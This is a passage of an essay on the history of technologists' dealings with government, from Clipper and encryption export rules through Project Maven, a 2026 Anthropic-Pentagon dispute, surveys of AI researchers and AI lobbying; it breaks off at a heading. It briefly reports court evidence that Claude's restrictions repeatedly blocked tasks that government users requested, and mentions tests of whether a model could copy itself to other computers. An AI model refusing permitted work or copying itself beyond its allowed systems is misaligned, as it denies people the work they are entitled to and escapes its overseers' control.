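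The Clipper scheme depended on a block of data that each chip sent at the start of a conversation. The block contained the information investigators needed, and the receiving chip would not work unless the block passed a check. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, pointed out that the check was only 16 bits long, so a user could try random blocks until one passed. This would take about 65,536 attempts on average, or about 42 minutes on the prototype he tested. The conversation would then be properly encrypted, but investigators would find nothing useful in the block. The attack was too slow for most phone calls but fast enough for stored files and email. Buyers had shown little interest in Clipper even before this, and the administration gave it up within a few years.

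Meanwhile the government was investigating Phil Zimmermann, a programmer who had released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy in 1991. American law classed strong encryption as a munition, and copies of the program had spread abroad over the internet, so prosecutors considered charging him with exporting arms without a license. Supporters published the source code as a book to argue that the government was restricting speech. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without filing charges.

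The export rules also affected large companies. Software for foreign customers usually had to use 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion possibilities, while the American version could use 128-bit keys. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in eight days with borrowed computers. Companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and in 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended looser controls. The administration moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list that year and ended most of the remaining controls in January 2000. But many web servers still supported the old weak keys years later, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick those servers into using them.

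Many security engineers concluded that officials would demand weak products and not notice the flaws. That is somewhat unfair to the officials, who had a real problem monitoring criminals' communications and employed some of the best cryptographers in the world. Someone outside the government found Clipper's weakness because they were able to examine it. A regulator that tests AI models in secret could make a similar mistake, however many experts it hires.

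### A light touch for the internet, and a lawsuit against Microsoft

The same administration was much more relaxed about online business. Its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, published in July 1997, stated that the private sector should lead, that governments should avoid undue restrictions, and that any necessary laws should be simple and predictable. Technology companies had asked for this and were pleased with it. An essay in *Communications of the ACM* credits American leadership in technology partly to that decision and argues for treating AI the same way. It contrasts the United States with European countries that were more cautious and lost talent. It also points out that the people hurt by delay are easy to overlook, and attributes up to 15,000 deaths to the slow approval of an ulcer drug in the 1980s.

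The essay makes a good point about delay, but the internet comparison does not isolate the effect of regulation. American companies also had a huge home market, ample venture capital and decades of publicly funded research behind them. Self-regulation of privacy, which the framework favored, did poorly in its first large survey. In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) looked at about 1,400 websites and found that more than 85 percent collected personal information, while only 14 percent told visitors anything about how they used it. Congress passed a law that year protecting children's data. In 2000 a divided FTC asked for a general privacy law as well, but Congress has still not passed one.

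In May 1998 the Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft, accusing it of illegally protecting its Windows monopoly, in part by tying its web browser to Windows. Some technologists had asked the government to act. Netscape, whose browser was losing to Microsoft's, had sent the department a long complaint. The economist Milton Friedman warned in 1999 that Silicon Valley was acting against its own interests, because a government invited to deal with one company would later regulate the others.

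A judge ordered Microsoft's breakup in June 2000. A year later an appeals court upheld much of the finding that Microsoft had broken the law, but threw out the breakup and took the case away from the judge, who had talked to reporters about it. Under the settlement, Microsoft had to share technical information with competitors, and three outside software experts gained access to its source code and staff to check that it complied. The arrangement lasted until 2011. Bill Gates later blamed the distraction of the case for Microsoft's failure in mobile phones. Other founders mostly learned to build up their lobbying operations before they needed them.

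The work of those three experts suggests that a small team with real access can do a great deal to help a government supervise a software company. But they had the backing of a court order, and they were checking compliance with known duties. Judging whether a new AI model is dangerous would be harder.

### Surveillance and a locked iPhone

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents showing how American intelligence agencies obtained data from technology companies. The agencies got some of it through legal demands that the companies could not discuss. Yahoo had fought one in a secret court in 2008 and lost, and the government had threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. The documents also showed that the NSA and its British counterpart had tapped the links between data centers belonging to Google and Yahoo, without telling either company. Google's engineers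 were furious, and the company sped up its work to encrypt that traffic.

Reporting on the documents also pointed to an NSA back door in a random number generator that NIST had published as a standard in 2006. NIST told people to stop using it and formally withdrew it in 2014. This matters for AI because companies now give their models to an office inside NIST for testing. Testers who find a way around a model's safeguards should tell the developer, but an intelligence agency might prefer to keep the method for its own use.

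Even the companies most angry with the government asked for legislation when it would restrain officials. After Snowden's disclosures, eight large companies called for laws to limit surveillance, make government demands more transparent and strengthen court oversight. In 2015 Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of American phone records.

Apple's dispute with the FBI began after a couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The FBI had one attacker's iPhone but not its passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that removed this protection and let the FBI enter guesses electronically. Each guess takes at least 80 milliseconds, so a computer could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes. Apple refused. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, argued that the software would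 endanger every iPhone if it leaked, and that other governments would demand it too. The Justice Department replied that it was asking for help with one phone.

The case ended without a ruling because the FBI paid an outside firm that found a way into the phone. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2018 that the FBI had not asked all its own specialists and contractors before telling the court that it needed Apple. One contractor had been about 90 percent of the way to a solution. Apple took the outcome as support for holding out. The case also shows that an agency can badly misjudge its own abilities.

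### Google's employees and Project Maven

In 2018, Google employees pressed the company to stop working on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. The Pentagon had far more video than its analysts could watch, and Google's executives wanted more government business. After the contract became widely known within the company, about 4,000 employees signed a letter against it and around a dozen resigned. Google announced in June that it would not renew the contract, and a few days later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

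Google employees learned that they could overrule executives when the company found them hard to replace. Defense officials learned to look for other suppliers, and companies such as Palantir took on the work. The employees' victory proved temporary, and so did Google's pledge on weapons, which it removed in February 2025. Any commitment that rests on staff pressure has this weakness. The employees were protesting against working for the military, which had little to do with whether the government should regulate Google.

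### Marc Andreessen's account of 2024

In interviews in late 2024, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm has invested heavily in AI start-ups, gave another reason for distrust. He said Biden administration officials had told him that spring not to bother funding AI start-ups. By his account, they expected two or three large companies to dominate AI under close government control. When he objected that the mathematics was already public, they answered that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do it again. Andreessen said the meetings helped persuade him to support Trump.

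Nobody has published a record of the meetings, and the administration's stated policy mostly conflicted with Andreessen's account of them. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI directed agencies to promote competition. In July 2024 a Commerce Department report recommended that the government monitor the risks of models with published weights but not restrict them for the time being. In support of his account, Andreessen could cite an export rule from Biden's last full week in office, which would have limited where companies could send the weights of the most advanced unpublished models.

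The remark about physics has a basis in fact, since the 1946 Act did make a whole subject secret. An official might have meant it as a threat or as a historical comparison, and one side's memory of the meeting is not enough to tell which. Whether or not the story was accurate, it influenced how founders and investors thought about regulation. It also describes the outcome Stigler would have predicted.

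### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the most recent case, Anthropic, which had been calling for more regulation of AI, came into conflict with the Pentagon. It had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argues that current models are too unreliable for such weapons and that surveillance law has not caught up with AI. The government can already buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life.

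According to DW, a Pentagon spokesman said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If that is taken at face value, the dispute was more about who would decide than about what the military planned to do. The Pentagon has a serious argument that elected governments make military decisions and that an army cannot let a supplier veto lawful operations. Anthropic answered that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

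On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was labeling the company a supply chain risk and forbade military contractors to do any business with it. KIOS's *OpenAI announces Pentagon deal after Trump bans Anthropic* (2026) reports that within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon had also threatened to force Anthropic to remove its safeguards under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry in emergencies. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, because the supply chain label implied that the company was a danger while using the Act implied that its model was essential.

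Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and the courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic on August 27. National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW* (2026) explains that Lin found the government had punished the company for its public statements about AI safety and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The government conceded that no statute authorized the ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Lin also noted that officials kept discussing work with Anthropic's newer Mythos model, which was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers.

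Four weeks later a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other statute by two votes to one. The statute in the California case concerns sabotage by an adversary, while the one in Washington covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that manipulation need not involve bad intent. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that, on this reading, training Claude to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulation. A developer's safeguards could therefore bring it under a law against supply chain risks.

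The courts also read the government's motives differently, which matters to any company thinking of speaking up for regulation. The D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) attributes the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term and rejects the claim that the company's support for regulation was the reason. The judges also had evidence that restrictions in Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract barred its use in an ongoing operation overseas. Amodei had said that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the two exceptions had not held back the military's use of its models. Both accounts could be true, since Claude's training restricts more than those two uses.

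In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The dispute is separate from the government's June 2026 order against Anthropic's models.

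Others in the industry also saw a threat to themselves. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, although OpenAI had taken on Pentagon work. CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, calls the appeals ruling troubling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Seventeen former national security officials told the court that developers would be less willing to build in safeguards if the Pentagon could label any it disliked a supply chain risk, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The administration was publicly divided. In September the commerce secretary suggested that Anthropic and Trump were "in tune", while a senior Pentagon official insisted that the designation still stood, according to FedScoop's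 *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026).

### Do these cases justify avoiding regulation?

A technologist could reasonably decide from these cases to keep away from Washington, but people remember fights better than routine cooperation, and a different selection would show more of the latter. People in technology rarely mention early aviation, perhaps because it turned out well. In the 1920s American aircraft makers and airlines lobbied for federal safety rules because customers were afraid to fly. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required pilots to be licensed and aircraft to be certified, and commercial aviation grew quickly.

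The conflicts also concerned very different government demands. With Clipper and the iPhone, officials wanted products to be less secure. Snowden revealed secret data collection, Project Maven and the Anthropic dispute concerned military use, and the Microsoft case concerned competition. Only the biologists were dealing mainly with rules to prevent accidents, and their field flourished under those rules. An engineer can refuse to build a back door and support mandatory testing without contradiction. A regulator that made AI companies protect their models from theft would be asking for stronger security, whereas the FBI wanted Apple to weaken it.

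Some of the distrust carries over to safety rules, because the same government would write them. Officials who can demand a model for testing also learn what it can do for an army or an intelligence service. An administration angry with a company could use a safety power against it, much as the Pentagon used a procurement law against Anthropic. Companies therefore have good reason to want narrow powers, prompt court review and a tester somewhat independent of the security agencies. These concerns are about how to design a regulator, and the physicists of 1945 raised similar ones while asking for a new agency.

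Technologists have also benefited from public money. The Defense Department paid for the network that became the internet, and military and space programs bought most of the early integrated circuits. A National Science Foundation grant supported the Stanford research that led to Google. Before the Second World War, many American scientists feared that government money would cost them their academic freedom. Fredrickson writes that biomedical researchers soon found those fears groundless, because panels of fellow scientists judged who should get the grants. Funding is easier to accept than regulation, and a grant can come with conditions, as Cline discovered. But there were also decades when technologists and officials worked together well enough to leave no grievances to retell.

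The Anthropic dispute might even give companies a reason to ask for more legislation. Amodei used a contract to forbid surveillance that he thought Congress should have restricted, and the Pentagon objected to a private company setting the limit. A statute on surveillance or autonomous weapons would have bound both Anthropic and the Pentagon, and a competitor could not have won the work by offering looser terms.

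## What surveys and interviews of technologists show

Surveys help show whether past quarrels with officials turned most technologists against regulation or only the people involved. But the surveys cover different groups, and the main ones provide little information about people inside frontier AI companies.

### Founders who favor higher taxes and fewer rules

*Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2019) reports a February 2017 survey of technology founders and chief executives. The researchers drew names at random from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies, and invited 4,245 people. Of these, 691 (16 percent) replied, and the analysis covers the 603 who were American citizens or residents. Most were millionaires. For comparison, the researchers also surveyed 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public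 in the same week.

The founders leaned heavily Democratic, and 75 percent had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016. Large majorities favored higher taxes on the rich, and large majorities favored universal health care even if it meant raising taxes. But 82 percent also thought the government should make it easier to fire workers, and 70 percent opposed regulating Uber as strictly as taxis. They were also far more likely than Democratic donors to want labor unions to have less influence (74 percent versus 18 percent).

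Everyone also chose among four combinations of views, and only the founders mostly favored redistribution without tight regulation of business:

| Group | Regulate and redistribute | Redistribute only | Regulate only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology founders | 18% | 60% | 3% | 19% |
| Democratic donors | 63% | 35% | 1% | 2% |
| Republican donors | 3% | 21% | 2% | 75% |
| Democrats in the public | 54% | 36% | 6% | 4% |
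| Millionaires in the public | 32% | 30% | 9% | 29% |

Self-interest alone doesn't seem to explain founders' opposition to regulation, though they can profit from lighter rules on technology companies. To test this, Broockman and colleagues asked half the respondents whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand was high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday. If founders were only defending their own industry, they should have judged Uber more leniently, but 93 percent called Uber's pricing fair and 96 percent said the same of the florists. Most Democrats and Republicans in the public thought the florists were being unfair.

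A second experiment varied the industry named in the statement that government regulation "does more harm than good". On a scale from 1 to 4, with 4 being the strongest agreement, founders averaged 2.61 for business in general. Their average was 0.28 higher when the statement named the technology industry and 0.50 lower when it named finance, a gap of 0.78. The gap was also 0.78 among Democratic donors, although few of them had a founder's stake in technology.

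Broockman and colleagues also surveyed Stanford students to see whether people held these attitudes before starting careers in technology. Fifty-seven percent of computer science majors chose redistribution without tight regulation, compared with 39 percent of biology majors. The researchers acknowledge that the computer science majors might already have been thinking of their future companies, but that would make their support for taxing the rich harder to explain.

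These tests make narrow self-interest an unlikely explanation on its own. They are much weaker evidence about whether founders would oppose safety rules for AI. Many of the specific questions concerned labor and Uber, and a founder who wants to fire people easily could still accept mandatory testing of a model that can attack hospitals. On the general statement about business regulation, the founders' average was almost the same as that of ordinary Democrats, 2.58. The founders' average fell to 2.11 on the statement that regulating banks does more harm than good, so they leaned toward disagreeing with it.

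The survey also predates frontier AI, and the most common kind of respondent ran a company of about 100 people. The heads of the five or ten frontier developers would barely affect the results of a sample of 603.

### AI researchers

In September and October 2019, a team of social scientists surveyed 524 researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. About 17 percent of those invited took part. Asked how much they trusted various institutions to manage AI in the public interest, the researchers put the most trust in international and scientific organizations, a moderate amount in most Western technology companies, and little in national militaries, Chinese technology companies or Facebook. In a 2018 survey, by contrast, the American public trusted the US military about as much as university scientists. The researchers' particular wariness of militaries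 fits the 2018 protests over Project Maven, but they were willing to trust some public bodies.

More recent surveys include direct questions about regulation. For the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,013 American AI experts between August and October 2024, drawn from lists of authors and speakers at 21 conferences. Of these experts, 56 percent worried more that the US government would regulate AI too little than that it would go too far, and 53 percent had little or no confidence that it would regulate AI effectively. Among 5,410 members of the public, the figures were about 60 and 62 percent.

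Experts' trust in AI companies seems to vary with where they work. Six in ten of the university experts Pew surveyed had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies. Working in the industry may make people trust it more, or people who already trust it may be more willing to work there.

Few AI researchers name regulation as their greatest worry about AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports answers that 4,260 researchers worldwide gave in June and July 2024. When asked for their single greatest worry, 4 percent mentioned regulation, 11 percent malicious use and 3 percent a threat to human existence. The 4 percent included people who feared too little regulation, too much, or bad regulation. A researcher who named malicious use might well want a law against it, so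 the low figure does not show indifference to regulation.

Many researchers also doubt that outsiders understand their field well. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which 55 percent of the 671 people who answered one question attributed public concern about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. That belief could make even someone who takes the risks seriously reluctant to involve legislators.

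The clearest change over time is that more researchers want society to give AI safety research more priority. About half did in 2016, compared with 68 percent in 2019 and 70 percent in 2023, so most of the rise came before ChatGPT. It is hard to say whether researchers have come to trust governments more or less, because none of the newer surveys repeated the 2019 questions about trust in institutions. The researcher surveys published in 2025 and 2026 were conducted in 2024, so they cannot show how researchers reacted to the Trump administration's policies or to company leaders' 2026 calls for oversight.

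### Agreement on regulation, disagreement on rules

Support for regulation can drop when a survey asks about a specific rule. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers about AI systems that might have experiences of their own, such as pain. Of these researchers, 78 percent disagreed that governments should never regulate such systems. But only 41 percent favored regulating them immediately, while 40 percent were against it, and 66 percent opposed a ban. Among the public, 66 percent wanted immediate regulation.

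Researchers also disagree about copyright. In a University College London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 25 percent of researchers in industry would let AI companies train on any publicly available data, compared with 20 percent of the British public (Tech Brew, 2025). Academic researchers were closer to the public's view, and were even more likely than the public to say that companies should need creators' explicit permission. *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), an earlier summary of the survey, reports that researchers and the public also disagree about who should be responsible for using AI safely.

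So a company that opposes a particular bill may employ many people who support regulation, and some of them may oppose the same bill.

### Who answers the surveys

Response rates are low enough to matter. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6 percent, which matches the share of those invited who started the questionnaire (7,595 of 99,516). Only 5.3 percent of those invited finished it, and 4.3 percent (4,260 people) gave usable replies. AI Impacts' *FAQ* puts the rate at 4 percent and contrasts it with 15 percent for the group's own 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors*. The two teams are rivals, and O'Donovan and colleagues in turn criticize AI Impacts for asking researchers to estimate the probability of human extinction.

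Those questions put off Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read them and declined to take part, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many researchers who share his views also declined, the survey would overstate how worried the field is.

Even a moderate difference in willingness to reply can change a survey's result. If experts who worried about too little regulation were twice as likely as other experts to answer Pew, the 56 percent of respondents who had that worry would correspond to 39 percent of the experts Pew approached. If they were half as likely to answer, the figure would be 72 percent.

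Surveys of the public also have low response rates. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2025) reports a rate of 3 percent for the public survey if nonrespondents include everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. But pollsters can use census figures to give more weight to underrepresented groups. No comparable count of AI researchers exists, so Pew left its expert results unweighted and says they represent only the people who replied.

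Employees of frontier AI companies are especially hard to identify in these data. Of the researchers in the University College London survey, 77 percent worked in universities or research organizations. Pew separated out respondents at private companies, but their employers could be anything from a small consultancy to OpenAI. The statement that AI company employees signed in July 2026 doesn't show what frontier AI employees as a whole think, because it includes only people who agreed with it.

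### The public wants more regulation and doubts the government

Americans agree more about whether the government is doing enough to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 citizens in February and March 2026, in which 65 percent said the government had done too little and 8 percent said too much. Those who said "too little" included 77 percent of Democrats, 53 percent of Republicans and a majority of independents.

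*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that 67 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that this share rose from 54 to 74 percent among Democrats after Trump replaced Biden, while it fell from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans.

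People seem to be judging the administration at least as much as the government's institutional capacity, and few of them were probably thinking about CAISI's staffing. The AI experts Pew surveyed answered while Biden was president, and their views may have shifted in the same way since. Distrust of government also does not imply trust in companies. In both years, 59 percent of the public lacked confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly.

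Wording changes the size of these majorities. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which favors regulation, polled 1,007 likely voters recruited from opt-in online panels (*AI Safety Majority Report*, 2026). AIPI's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that support for oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent across eight wordings. A ban on a local data center drew 57 percent when the alternative was a center with no AI-specific rules, but only 38 percent when the alternative included mandatory safeguards. As an advocacy group, AIPI has reasons to choose wordings that help its case, but required review beat voluntary review by 65 percent to 22, and small changes in phrasing could not easily explain a margin that wide.

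### How policy experts think companies influence the rules

Companies affect regulation through their dealings with officials, which surveys rarely capture. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were in Europe and Britain. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. The interviews therefore show how close observers see the companies' dealings with officials, which the companies might describe differently.

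The interviewees saw a list of ways to influence policy, could add others, and said which mattered most in AI. They most often named these:

| Channel | What companies do | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Shape which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials in meetings, at events and over dinner | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund university research or supply computing power for it | 10 |
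| Information management | Choose what to disclose and what to withhold | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence press coverage | 7 |

Agenda-setting can be subtle. A company that publishes a safety framework may be trying to reduce risk, but it also gives legislators a ready-made model for a law. In one interview, grantmakers at a foundation described companies telling officials that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, identified 249 instances of what they count as capture mechanisms, and also found that influence over public debate was among the most common. One of the arguments they found most often was that regulation stifles innovation. But Wei and colleagues use the term "capture" only when influence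 produces a policy that harms the public, and most of their interviewees did not think US AI policy had been captured in this sense.

Most interviewees feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, the danger Stigler emphasized in his theory. One of the three, an economist, thought barriers to entry hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

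Interviewees also linked companies' influence to governments' lack of expertise. The former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue over technical details, which they know far better than officials do, and compared this to debating the military about its own statistics. Another interviewee recalled that enforcement agencies let Facebook carry racially targeted housing advertisements for years because the agencies did not understand what was happening and lacked the capacity to act. Hiring technical staff would help, but companies sometimes pay for those positions, and the former staffer thought more expertise could make Congress less likely to pass the strictest kinds of rules.

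The interviewees disagreed about why some companies ask for regulation. Some thought certain companies sincerely cared about public safety. Others suspected them of wanting to embarrass a competitor, or to write their existing practices into law so that competitors would bear the same costs. Wei and colleagues add, citing press reports, that many companies support AI regulation much less in private than in public.

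## What technologists argued and lobbied for, 2022 to 2026

Before 2023, people who worked on AI safety seldom asked governments to restrict AI, although many thought it could kill everyone. They debated alternatives on LessWrong, a forum that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. A post there, *Our current big stupid*, says they thought it "gauche" to ask governments to make dangerous AI illegal, and had nothing ready when the public turned out to be open to the idea. One reader replied that politicians would not have taken the subject seriously before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

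### Why AI safety researchers kept away from governments

Many technologists expected officials to misunderstand the problem, or to understand it and do nothing. They often cited gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Governments had not banned it even after a pandemic, so a ban on AI development, which was far more profitable, seemed hopeless. According to a reply to the same post, Yudkowsky still thought in early 2023 that people working on AI policy were naive, and suggested they first try to get gain-of-function research banned to learn how hard it is to change policy.

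Others feared that officials would see that AI will be powerful but not that it might escape control, since the power is easier to see. A general who saw only the power might start a crash program to build it. Einstein's letter warning Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb is an uncomfortable precedent, because the US government eventually built one itself.

Some technologists did not trust governments with the technology at all. In 2015 the *New Yorker* reported that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, had told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorize people. People who thought this way often preferred that a careful company build powerful AI first.

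Politics also had a bad reputation on the forum. In a 2007 essay, "Politics is the Mind-Killer", Yudkowsky argued that people in a political fight treat arguments as soldiers and defend every one on their own side. He was advising writers to choose nonpolitical examples, but the title became a general warning. One commenter on *Our current big stupid* worried that AI safety would become a sign of party loyalty, as Covid precautions had after beginning as a shared effort. Another said the forum seemed to lean libertarian, with users asking "how can me and my smart technical friends save the world" rather than what governments could do.

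These fears are in tension, since a government too clumsy to restrain AI might also be too clumsy to win a race to build it. They are consistent only if governments are much better at funding weapons than at limiting them, which the history of the 1940s makes believable.

Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, answered many of them in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, a December 2022 essay. Grace made fun of people who were bold enough to try building a machine that would remake the world but who thought it "delusional" to ask companies to stop. The essay lists valuable technologies that societies have held back, including human cloning, geoengineering and the recombinant DNA experiments that biologists postponed in the 1970s.

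Grace also questioned the comparison with an arms race. The winner of an ordinary arms race is safer than the loser, but if the first powerful AI would probably kill everyone, including its builders, each side does better by stopping, whatever the other does. This argument holds only if the danger is very high and both sides believe it is. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team can reduce the danger by being careful, but competition still gives every team a reason to take risks.

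### What happened when they tried

Grace thought people outside the field would not be hard to convince, and advocates have since tested this. Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023 and found many of them open-minded. The British campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 70 legislators between late 2024 and May 2025. Few of them knew much about the risks, but more than a third publicly backed its campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI. By December 2025, over 100 members of Britain's legislatures had done so. Both reports come from advocates describing their own work, and legislators can listen politely without being persuaded. Still, the reports are some evidence against the belief that officials could not understand.

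Yudkowsky changed his approach too. In March 2023 he called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. He had not necessarily become more hopeful about governments, as one LessWrong reader illustrated with made-up probabilities. In this example, Yudkowsky at first thinks disaster is 50 percent likely if people rely on safety research and 99 percent likely if they rely on a ban. After the research goes badly, those figures become 99 and 95 percent, so the ban is the better bet but would still probably fail. Another reader objected that Yudkowsky's real figure for research in early 2023 was probably about 98 percent.

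By 2026 some advocates wanted many more researchers to take up advocacy. One, who had spent two years meeting European officials, argued that political will was scarcer than ideas, because companies were not applying even well-known precautions. That advocate counted about 40 members of Congress who had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023, but still more than three researchers for every advocate in American AI governance. The Center for AI Policy, one of the few groups lobbying Congress for binding safety rules, had closed in 2025 for lack of money.

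The same advocate described about ten organizations that took catastrophic risk seriously in private but named no specific risk in their joint paper to an international consultation, because they feared officials would stop reading. Some researchers doubted that the known precautions were enough and thought only less accomplished researchers should switch to advocacy. People disagree about how much the community had neglected policy. A LessWrong moderator classified a sample of posts about AI and found that 34 percent clearly concerned governance, but a critic who went through the same titles counted 15 percent at most.

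### What companies asked for and what they opposed

Company executives were asking for rules while many safety researchers were still debating whether to do so. On May 16, 2023, Altman gave a Senate subcommittee a three-part plan. A new agency would license models above a certain capability level and could revoke their licenses. It would also set safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself onto other computers. Independent experts would check that companies complied. In July, Dario Amodei asked the same subcommittee for a testing and auditing regime and more money for research on measuring AI systems, as The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* recounts.

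OpenAI was much less enthusiastic about regulation when it lobbied in Europe. In June 2023 *TIME* published documents showing that the company had urged EU officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk under the AI Act, a classification that would have brought heavy legal duties. Wanting light rules for GPT-3 is consistent with wanting licenses for future, far more capable models. The 2023 licensing plan is harder to reconcile with Altman's testimony of May 2025, when he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI.

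California's SB 1047 tested companies' support for regulation in 2024. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. Academics including Fei-Fei Li said it would discourage developers from publishing model weights, because they might be held responsible for what other people did with a modified copy. These were serious objections, and several Democratic members of Congress shared them.

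Legislators addressed two of Anthropic's objections to the bill by dropping a proposed state agency and narrowing the attorney general's power to act before any harm occurred. Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of frontier companies, some of whose employers were lobbying against it. Two former OpenAI researchers pointed out that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but now opposed an actual bill. Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous.

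In 2025 much of the industry tried to stop states from regulating AI. OpenAI proposed in March that companies working voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state laws. In May the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. Supporters pointed to the hundreds of AI bills in state legislatures and the cost of complying with 50 different sets of rules. That is a real problem for a company selling one model nationwide, but the moratorium came with no federal safety rules to replace the state laws. Amodei opposed it in the *New York Times*, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it. After a second attempt in Congress stalled, Trump signed an executive order in December that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

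### Money for lobbying and elections

OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Over the same years, Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000 and then to slightly more than $3 million. Meta spent over $24 million in 2024, though that covered many subjects besides AI. The filings list the bills a company lobbied on but not its position, so they cannot show whether Anthropic lobbied for rules and OpenAI against them.

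Election spending is easier to interpret. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes most state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 and reported raising $125 million that year. Its largest backers included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave his own money. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI's president were therefore funding opposite sides of the argument before any of the 2026 calls for oversight.

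### The July 2026 statement

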